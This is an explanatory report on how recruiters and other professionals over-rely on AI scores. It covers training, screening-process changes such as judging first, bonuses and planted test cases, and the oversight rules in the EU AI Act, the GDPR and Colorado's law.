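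In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The trial can't settle this, because no doctor received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The source did matter in the French recruitment experiment, where the same bad advice misled more professionals when it came from software than from the head of an agency. But the objection is still a good one for course designers. If much of the harm comes from plausible wrong information in general, lessons on how language models work address only part of the problem, and recruiters also need to know how to check a claim about an applicant.

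An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, shows the opposite weakness. Its 58 doctors had also been through AI training, and those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. Yet the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained users must have ignored or misused much of its good advice. This trial had no untrained group either.

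The physicians in the later trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences had also had AI training, but they still did better when the screen showed how reliable each recommendation was likely to be.

A lecture is a more realistic comparison for most employers. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, and then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. After using it, 65 were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They knew it had swayed them, but apparently not whether it had swayed them in the right direction. Again, everyone had heard the lecture, so its own effect is unknown.

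### HR managers who rated their own knowledge

The study closest to recruitment did not include any training. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) asked 410 HR managers in Germany to rate their own AI literacy on 15 statements, such as "I can name weaknesses of artificial intelligence", and then divided them into low, medium and high literacy groups.

The managers first saw a dashboard copied from a real recruitment product. It gave each applicant a rank, a grade and a skill match, without explaining any of them. The applicant in first place had an A but a much lower skill match than the people below, and nothing on the screen said why. Each manager then saw a second version with one of three explanations added:

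- the features of the application that influenced the result
- what would have to change for the result to be different
- the criteria that the model uses for ranking in general

All three explanations slightly raised managers' ratings of the dashboard for qualities such as trustworthiness, transparency and usefulness. Average ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, from about 3. The increase was statistically significant only among managers with medium or high literacy.

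The managers also judged five statements about what the dashboard showed, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". They could answer yes, no or "you can't tell". The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after each explanation.

| Explanation added | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
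| What would change the result | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Someone guessing at random would get about 1.7 of the five right, so none of the groups understood the dashboard well. Stating the ranking criteria significantly lowered every group's scores, possibly because a list of criteria makes people feel they can answer a question when the right response is still "you can't tell". Tiredness may have contributed, since everyone saw the plain dashboard first, but it can't be the only cause because scores didn't fall with every explanation.

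The one large improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, needs some caution because those managers started far below everyone else, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect that something was unusual about the group. If they had started at around 2.4, like the other two high-literacy groups, the gain would have been about one point instead of 1.4, which would still be the best result in the table. A simple list of what influenced a grade may well help people who know something about AI.

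On the plain dashboard (the first number in each cell), all three groups of managers who rated their literacy as high got fewer answers right than any group that rated it low or medium. This result is more troubling for anyone who relies on self-assessment. Kalff and Simbeck think the cause may be overconfidence. A manager who believes she understands such systems may read more into the grade than the screen supports.

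The study doesn't show that a course would have the same effect, because people who call themselves knowledgeable may differ from people who have been taught. It also tested whether managers understood the screen, but they never had to decide whether a grade was wrong.

### Feeling more literate

Courses can make people feel more AI-literate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of AI and persuasion, American adults who role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4 points). An employer who judged the exercise by these self-ratings would conclude that it had worked.

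Such ratings may be a very poor measure of what people do. Clerc and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask their pupils about ChatGPT, including whether they knew its limits and considered it reliable. Their answers had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems. The questionnaire wasn't validated for that age group, but the pupils' behaviour during the task did predict their scores.

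People who feel AI-literate may judge their own performance less accurately. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on research in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and the more AI-literate users overestimated by more. Candelon and colleagues wondered whether training had similarly made the consultants too sure of their ability to use GPT-4, but nobody measured the consultants' confidence, so this is a guess. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. That fits the shorter time they spent on the case but doesn't explain why training might have made the problem worse.

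Misplaced confidence could do damage by making a recruiter check less. In Dell'Acqua's model, she stops studying files once she is sure enough of the grade. A course may convince her that she would notice most bad grades at first glance, so she stops reading files that she used to read. If the course hasn't made her better at noticing them, she will miss errors that she used to catch.

Experience using AI doesn't clearly protect people either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), explanations in words were the most misleading kind for people without AI experience, who switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. Bar charts misled people with experience most often, at 59.0%. People with experience were also slightly less likely than those without it to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong (47.1% against 51.0%). A recruiter who has learned to distrust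 a chatbot's prose might still accept a chart of an applicant's skills.

### Why knowing how AI works may not be enough

Suppose a course teaches the payroll recruiter, correctly, that 20 in every 100 grades are wrong. If she accepts all 100, she makes 80 correct decisions. If she responds to the course by rejecting 20 grades at random, she can expect to reject 4 wrong ones and 16 right ones, which leaves her with 68 correct decisions. Knowing the error rate helps her judge how much checking might be worthwhile, but like a general warning, it doesn't help her choose which grades to check.

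Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways people come to doubt an answer. Something in the answer may look wrong, such as a contradiction, or people may know that certain kinds of content, such as figures or citations, are more error-prone. A general course could in principle teach people which kinds of content are error-prone, for instance that software often garbles dates when it reads a CV. Whether that works is an open question, because none of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared how closely people check different kinds of content.

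A general course may also teach recruiters to look for the wrong kind of error. Many lessons on AI are now about chatbots that invent facts. A recruiter who has learned to look for invented facts will find none in a grade that copies the employer's old hiring habits, and may feel reassured. The Berlin students who had practised on one kind of failure missed the other, and a lecture is unlikely to carry over to a new kind of failure better than practice did.

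The case for teaching AI literacy is stronger when the teaching is more specific. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that knowing a system's capabilities and limits helps people decide when to rely on it. Among other things, it suggests correcting particular misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation faithfully describes how it reached an answer. That lesson would have been useful to many of the consultants, who told Candelon and colleagues that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing, although the model had produced them after the recommendation.

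The same work points out that a score of 85% on a standard test for language models means little to an ordinary user, and proposes plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave. For the payroll software, such a summary might show how many two-column CVs in 100 come out with the wrong dates, and how often the software misses a required qualification. An employer could get rough figures by comparing a sample of past applications with the software's version of them. These figures would apply only to that tool, and the employer would have to check again after each update.

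## Which changes to the screening process support or replace training?

Changes to the screening process can get recruiters to open files they would otherwise skip, but most do little to help them recognise an error once a file is open. They therefore support training more than they replace it. The exception is when a good applicant gets a low score and nobody opens the file, because a process change can get that file opened and training recruiters to judge the scores in front of them does not.

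### When accepting a doubtful score makes sense

Some researchers blame the task more than the person doing it. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), an article on bias in forensic mental health assessments, calls it a fallacy that only incompetent or unethical experts are biased. It argues that being aware of one's own biases isn't enough and that experts need outside structure.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, blame incentives. Their model resembles Dell'Acqua's, except that a person who studies the file can still get it wrong. Let P_AI be the probability that the recommendation is right and P_H the probability that the recruiter is right if she studies the file. A right decision earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and studying the file costs her λ in effort. She does best for herself by accepting the recommendation whenever

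P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose that γ and β are both 1, λ is 0.2, and a recruiter would be right 80% of the time if she read the file. She should then accept any recommendation that is at least 70% likely to be right without reading the file. If it is 75% likely to be right, she knowingly gives up five correct decisions in 100 because they aren't worth the effort of reading. A course that taught her the exact probabilities wouldn't change her decision.

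Making checks easier would support or replace training. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Payroll software could therefore show the relevant line of the CV beside each claim about an applicant. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets discourage checking because they reward quick acceptance.

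The argument assumes that the recruiter knows both probabilities, which she may not. If she thinks a recommendation is 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%, she will accept it even if reading the file takes her no time or effort. This is a realistic problem, since most people in Li and Yang's first experiment didn't notice that their AI was overconfident, and better incentives don't solve it. Holstein and colleagues themselves describe incentives as one cause of overreliance, alongside cognitive causes.

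### Judging the applicant before seeing the score

A recruiter who sees an A grade before reading a CV may look for reasons to agree with it. If she has to record her own decision before seeing the grade, it can't influence how she reads the CV.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order on 150 members of the public in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group judged each case, then saw an AI's verdict and confirmed or changed their own judgement. The other group saw the AI's verdict before judging. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

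| Participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the verdict, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement, both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people judged better if they did so before seeing its verdict, but much of the benefit disappeared once they saw it. The remaining nine-point difference could be due to chance. Only 25 of 150 people accepted the wrong verdict outright, but another 67 settled for "medium", much as a recruiter might move a good applicant to the "maybe" pile. When the AI was right, people who hadn't yet seen its verdict did worse.

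Other results are also mixed on whether people do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such benefit among 70 American doctors diagnosing written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted it first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors had little to gain from overruling it.

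*Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) is the closest test in hiring. Its 122 participants, 71% of them students, filled five sales manager jobs by listening to one-minute recordings from six applicants per job. Some saw an automated ranking before listening, some after making a first choice, and some not at all. Those who saw it after a first choice were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff. The ranking didn't significantly improve choices or save time, but by the fourth job nearly everyone was choosing a top applicant anyway.

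The ranking was always right, so the experiment can't show whether judging candidates before seeing it helps people catch errors. It matched 84% of participants' first choices, and Langer and colleagues think they treated it as feedback on their performance. A recruiter who treats a faulty ranking that way could learn to doubt her good decisions.

Judging first also takes a lot of time in real screening. At three minutes per file, reading all 200 payroll applications takes ten hours, whereas reading only the 60 with an A or B takes three. An employer could instead hide the grades on a sample of files. If the software uses a language model, the model should produce its own judgement before it receives the recruiter's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers had influenced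 it.

### Making people wait or commit

Asking for a judgement first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they can accept advice automatically. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (2021) made it popular in AI research. In the experiment, 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace to reduce a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an explanation straight away, though they still followed some.

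Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard, which makes sense because someone can wait through a pause without using it to think.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that showing only part of an explanation, so that people had to work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. This held both for 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and for 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Both tasks have answers that people can check on the spot.

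In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants gave their lowest ratings to the forcing functions that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental workload and make people perform worse. A 30-second wait before each grade would add 100 minutes to the payroll recruiter's work over 200 applications, and she could spend that time reading email instead of reviewing the applications.

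### Paying for effort where the AI is weak

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who solve a case themselves and get it right. In their model, a bonus of λ ÷ P_H exactly cancels the incentive to accept the AI's output too often. For the recruiter above, the bonus would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, a quarter of the normal reward.

One study tested bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p for each, plus another 3p if they had chosen the answer themselves. The third earned 3p for each, plus 6p if they had chosen the answer themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

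| | Usual pay | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures finished, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus greatly reduced direct acceptance and seems to have improved accuracy on pictures where people usually beat the AI. But the accuracy gains are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Accuracy rose by only 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.25 on those pictures. With 60 people per group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

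The fall in acceptance also overstates how independent people became. With a bonus on every picture, participants chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with usual pay. Some agreed with the AI, but others admitted they did it for the money.

A more basic flaw is that the targeted bonus pays people extra to think only when the AI is unsure, so it doesn't reward them for catching confident errors. Accuracy on the pictures without a bonus didn't change significantly. A recruiter on this scheme would study the applicants marked "60% sure" but have no new reason to open the file of the A-grade applicant who has never run a payroll. Employers would also struggle to pay such a bonus fairly, since they rarely learn which decisions were right.

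### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) suggests that it can backfire when an employer worried about blind acceptance tracks how often each recruiter agrees with the software.

Almog hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would help decide which 30% of them got a second job at double pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be in the same AI-assisted task.

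Workers whose use of AI was visible switched to its answer less often (in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%), and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they did not get better at choosing when to switch. Telling workers that the specialist had heard about their strong track record made no difference.

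The workers had reason to worry about how relying on AI would look. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on picking an accurate worker. Workers feared most that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement.

Recruiters might respond differently, since some of those Surati and colleagues interviewed had managers who wanted them to use AI more. Recruiters with such managers could accept more wrong grades if their agreement rates were visible. Either way, the employer would be rewarding agreement or disagreement rather than the correct decisions it wants.

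### Planting errors in live work

An employer needs cases with known answers to judge whether recruiters decide correctly. It could put a few invented applications with wrong AI grades into the normal queue and tell each recruiter, right after she decides, whether she caught the error. This would extend her exposure to errors from training to her daily work, where they appear without warning among long runs of correct grades.

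It would also show which recruiters have stopped checking the AI's scores. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes the same problem in programming, where employers risk failures if they can't identify programmers who accept flawed AI-written code without evaluating it.

As in a training exercise, the planted files should include correct grades as well as grades that are too high and too low. If the recruiter has filtered out everyone below a B, she will never open a planted file wrongly graded D, and the employer will catch an omission error that her other decisions would not reveal.

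One week's results would be too few to estimate how often a recruiter catches planted errors. If a week's 200 applications include four planted errors and she catches two, her true success rate could be almost anything. After ten weeks at the same rate, she would have caught 20 of 40, and her true rate would probably lie between 35% and 65%.

The test must not harm real applicants, so the employer should never give a real person a false grade, and it should remove any invented applicant before the shortlist is final so that the place goes to someone real. Recruiters should know that the practice exists. Some will probably start looking for the invented files, so these need to look like ordinary ones.

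### Opening low-scored files at random

In one experiment in *Better Together*, the vacancy drew thousands of applicants, so recruiters had to filter them. Recruiters with access to AI interviews could concentrate on applicants who had passed the AI's threshold. Gaube and colleagues warn that recruiters can miss an unsuitable AI evaluation because they have too many applicants and too little time.

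An employer can counter this by making recruiters review a random sample of the applicants they would otherwise skip. Suppose that 140 of the 200 payroll applicants have a C or D, and seven of those 140 are suitable. Reviewing 20 of the 140 at random takes an hour at three minutes each. The recruiter can expect to find one suitable applicant, but has about a one in three chance of finding none.

Reviewing a random sample of low-rated applications is a slow way to find people for a single vacancy, but over time it shows how often those ratings are wrong. If ten such reviews turn up ten suitable people among 200 files, the true share of suitable people among low-rated applicants is probably between 3% and 9%. The employer can then decide whether to move the cut-off, read more files or complain to the vendor. If recruiters picked the files that looked promising, they would find more good applicants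 per hour but couldn't estimate that share.

Recruiters should review these files with the grades hidden and some A and B applications mixed in. Otherwise they will know that every file has a low grade and expect to find no good candidates. They may also have the same biases as the software, so the employer should interview a few of the low-scored applicants to get evidence that doesn't depend on the CV.

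Recruiters at Jobindex already look beyond the AI's list when they search the database by hand. The people they contact can say whether the suggested job interests them. Kaya and Bogers report that Jobindex trained its software on this feedback, so someone the software left out can still influence later recommendations. But a recruiter's search finds the kind of person she is looking for, so it can't replace a random sample.

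### Someone still has to recognise the error

Defenders of training can reply that all these changes depend on a person who can recognise an error. Suppose a recruiter opens 30 of every 100 wrongly graded files and recognises the error in half of them, so she catches 15. If a new process gets her to open 60, she catches 30. If training raises her recognition rate to 75% instead, she catches 22 or 23. With both, she catches 45. If a filter keeps D-grade files from her, she catches no errors in them, however good her training.

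The experiments support both sides of this argument. A third of Agudo's participants misjudged the third case before the AI could mislead them, and Almog's freelancers took longer over their answers without improving them. More time and a fresh look do little to help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Gaube and colleagues say that people who oversee AI must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A better process mostly helps with the first of these, and the other two take skill.

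Sometimes no recruiter could recognise a scoring error from one applicant's file. In a worked example, Gaube and colleagues imagine software that scores recorded interviews and underrates people when poor audio or an unfamiliar accent garbles the transcript. With a warning about audio quality and transcription errors, the recruiter knows which scores to set aside. A technician watches for shifts in scores between groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether they are unfair. Writing the example also exposed a risk that two people with overlapping duties would each leave the problem to the other.

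### Which combinations researchers have tested

Several experiments combined two measures, but each varied only one of them:

| Experiment | What everyone got | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Reminder that the AI can err | Whether doctors judged first |
| Almog | Judging first | Whether an evaluator saw their AI use |
| Holstein and colleagues | The AI's confidence | Bonus |
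| Bahner and colleagues | Warning | Practice on failures |
| Qazi and colleagues | Earlier AI training | Traffic light and accuracy figure |

Only the last of these studies combined a course with a change to what people see at work. Every doctor in it had taken a course, so it can't show whether the cues would have helped untrained doctors as much. None of the five studies combined practice on wrong output with judging first, planted errors or random review, and none involved hiring. An employer that combines several of these measures can't assume that their benefits add up. For example, forced pauses and hidden grades both take time, and a hurried recruiter may compensate by reading each file less carefully.

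## What do laws and employers require of the people who review AI scores?

Lawmakers increasingly require employers to train the people who review AI scores and to give them authority to disagree. But neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's new law, the two most detailed examples, sets a test of whether a reviewer can tell a wrong score from a right one. Most of the specific duties also haven't started yet. This is how they stand in December 2026:

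| Rule | Who must act | What reviewers must get or have | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Vendor and employer | Support in developing AI literacy | February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Vendor | The means to stay aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Employer | Competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 for hiring |
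| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Employer | Training, authority, evidence and information about the tool | 1 January 2027 |

### A softer duty to teach AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act covers everyone who supplies or uses an AI system at work. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, reduced this to a duty to "support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

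The lawmakers explain in the preamble that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. Applicants may not lose much, since general courses seem to do little to protect them from wrong output. But employers now have even less legal reason to check whether their courses changed anyone's decisions.

One part of Article 4 favours more specific teaching, because it requires employers to consider the context in which staff will use the system and the people they will use it on. A lecture on how chatbots invent facts is a poor fit for staff who read AI scores for payroll applicants. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, which could lead employers to offer better courses or just give them a template to copy.

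### The hiring duties start in December 2027

The amendments postponed the AI Act's stricter duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists recruitment among the uses for which these duties now start on 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority", and to support them.

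Even after that date, many employers may not have to comply straight away. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market or in use before the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. If the hospital group buys its payroll screening software in 2026 and the vendor never changes the design much, Articles 14 and 26 might never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a public hospital could face a deadline that a private one does not. Vendors update hiring software often, so coverage will depend heavily on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

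### Why a duty to be aware is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can enforce the part of Article 14 about awareness of automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind. They see a considerable risk that vendors will treat the duty as merely giving notice. A vendor could put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and say that it had enabled awareness. They argue for a stricter reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On that reading, evidence that reviewers showed automation bias would count against the vendor.

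But someone would have to produce that evidence, and one bad decision isn't enough, since it may be an honest mistake. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias in experiments with many decisions, and recreating a company's screening process for a court case would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical option. An expert could look at what the reviewers had been told about the bias, or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

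Time stamps would expose a recruiter who approved 60 applicants in two minutes, but not one who acted like the Berlin students who opened every reading that contradicted the aid and still followed the aid.

Proving a bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a vendor promises that its software will select applicants from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, which is below the vendor's standard. The employer may still consider the result fair, and one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal. A court would apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. If the vendor, the employer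 and the court disagree about the right outcome, nobody can show that the software led the reviewer away from it.

This argument is convincing for disputes about fairness or about who would do a job best, but much weaker for factual errors. Whether the payroll supervisor has twelve years of experience or two is a matter of fact, and an employer that plants such errors in its queue can count how many its recruiters catch. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that testing an oversight arrangement in this way might be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require it of every high-risk system, because of the cost. They propose instead that the technical standards being written for the Act refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

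Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. Only vendors have an explicit duty concerning automation bias, but employers control much of what contributes to it, including workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving employers a matching duty, though it doesn't mention the bias.

### A law that worries about one kind of mistake

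Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. The Act doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice, although the HR professionals in the Commission's own experiment would have earned more by following the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't leave decisions to machines. They warn that vendors could respond by designing software that encourages reviewers to overrule it too often, harming employers and the applicants who are wrongly rejected as a result.

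An inspector who judged reviewers by how often they disagreed with the software would make this worse. In the earlier worked example, the software was right 80% of the time. The untrained recruiter agreed with it in 92 cases out of 100, the one who had learned to tell right scores from wrong ones in 86, and the one who had only become more suspicious in about 74. The suspicious recruiter would look the most independent by this measure, but she made the most mistakes.

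### When a human signature isn't enough

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to hiring. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Having a recruiter click the final button may not be enough to comply.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that assumption risky in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court asked whether the final loan decision was decisively based on the automated score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. They conclude that an employer could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

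The D-grade applicants seem especially exposed to this. If the recruiter filters the list to A and B, nobody reads the factory wages supervisor's file, and her rejection seems to rest only on the grade. Reminding the recruiter of the law may not help much, since people in the Graz experiment who read about this right and their own responsibility didn't check measurably more.

The GDPR may also change. A separate package of proposed amendments to it still had to go through the EU's legislative process at the start of July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

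Rules in the UK and California also consider whether a person was really involved in a decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that reviewers must play an active part and have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. Under regulations that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads a 92% match score as a 92% chance of success would struggle to meet the interpretation requirement.

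### Colorado's description of a competent reviewer

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) describes what a reviewer needs more fully than the AI Act does. "Meaningful human review" must come from a trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

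These requirements apply when an applicant who was turned down with the software's help asks for a review, and only as far as a review is commercially reasonable. They don't cover the recruiter who first screens the applications. The employer must tell rejected applicants within 30 days about the software's role and their rights.

This arrangement could catch omission errors that training can't. The payroll supervisor with the two-column CV has twelve years of experience. If she asks for the data behind her rejection and sees "two years", she will spot the error, and the law lets her have it corrected. Applicants can't demand to have the score itself corrected, so the army paymaster, whose facts the software read accurately, would have to ask for a review.

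It also depends on people asking for a review. Suppose that 190 of the 200 payroll applicants are rejected, a tenth of them ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take more than six hours, while reading all 140 C and D applications at three minutes each would take seven. The employer might do better to read more applications at the start, since applicants who don't ask for a review may have been misjudged just as badly.

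### What the reviewer's training should contain

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, fills in the details. It lists three subjects for the reviewer's training:

- accuracy and objectivity in making decisions
- the information that the software considers
- the subject matter itself, well enough to see whether more evidence would be worth having and to understand it

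The third subject is the most promising, because a reviewer who knows payroll work can tell what to ask someone like the army paymaster. The list doesn't require reviewers to practise on wrong output, which is the kind of training with the best experimental support. It also doesn't require a check that they can recognise an error after training.

The draft also sets conditions for the review. Where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or one of that person's subordinates. Senior managers must not steer her, and she must be protected from retaliation. She may not use any automated decision tool to help her, which would rule out using a second model to check the first.

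The reviewer must then work out what kind of review could change the result. If the software malfunctioned, the employer may be able to fix it and rerun the decision. If the software lacked important information or the case is unusual, she would probably need to look at further evidence from the applicant. This is sensible advice for the paymaster's case.

Two other parts of the draft are less reassuring. In an example about a shop's credit card, the reviewer confirms only that the software worked as intended, without examining the evidence behind the decision. The same check would miss the problem with a hiring model that copies the employer's old habits, because that model is also working as intended. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but a reviewer can look independent while mistakenly reversing a correct rejection.

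Colorado's rules changed after August. *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an October draft under which the software is presumed to have influenced any decision that matches a score the decision-maker saw. An employer can try to rebut this. *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes one standard the state had been considering, under which an employer could do so by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. That would give employers a legal reason to have recruiters judge candidates before seeing the score, although experiments have had mixed results on whether this improves decisions.

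Colorado adopted the rules on 19 November, so employers need to check the training list and the presumption against the final version. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement of the law while litigation continues. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court and could still stop it from taking effect on 1 January.

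### What employers can ask of vendors and recruiters

Colorado's law may help trainers most through its requirements for vendors. From January, vendors must tell employers about a tool's known limitations, including when it should not be used, and give instructions for human review where that applies. They must also report updates likely to affect the tool's output or performance. An employer could turn these disclosures into specific warnings for its recruiters and revise its practice cases whenever the vendor reports a change. Vendors have to disclose only the limitations they know about, so an employer would still need to test the tool on its own job applications.

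Even a recruiter with a certificate and full authority to override any grade has little chance to do so if her manager expects her to finish 200 applications by Friday. Article 26 requires employers to give reviewers "necessary support" as well as training. Enough time to open the files would be a reasonable first form of support.
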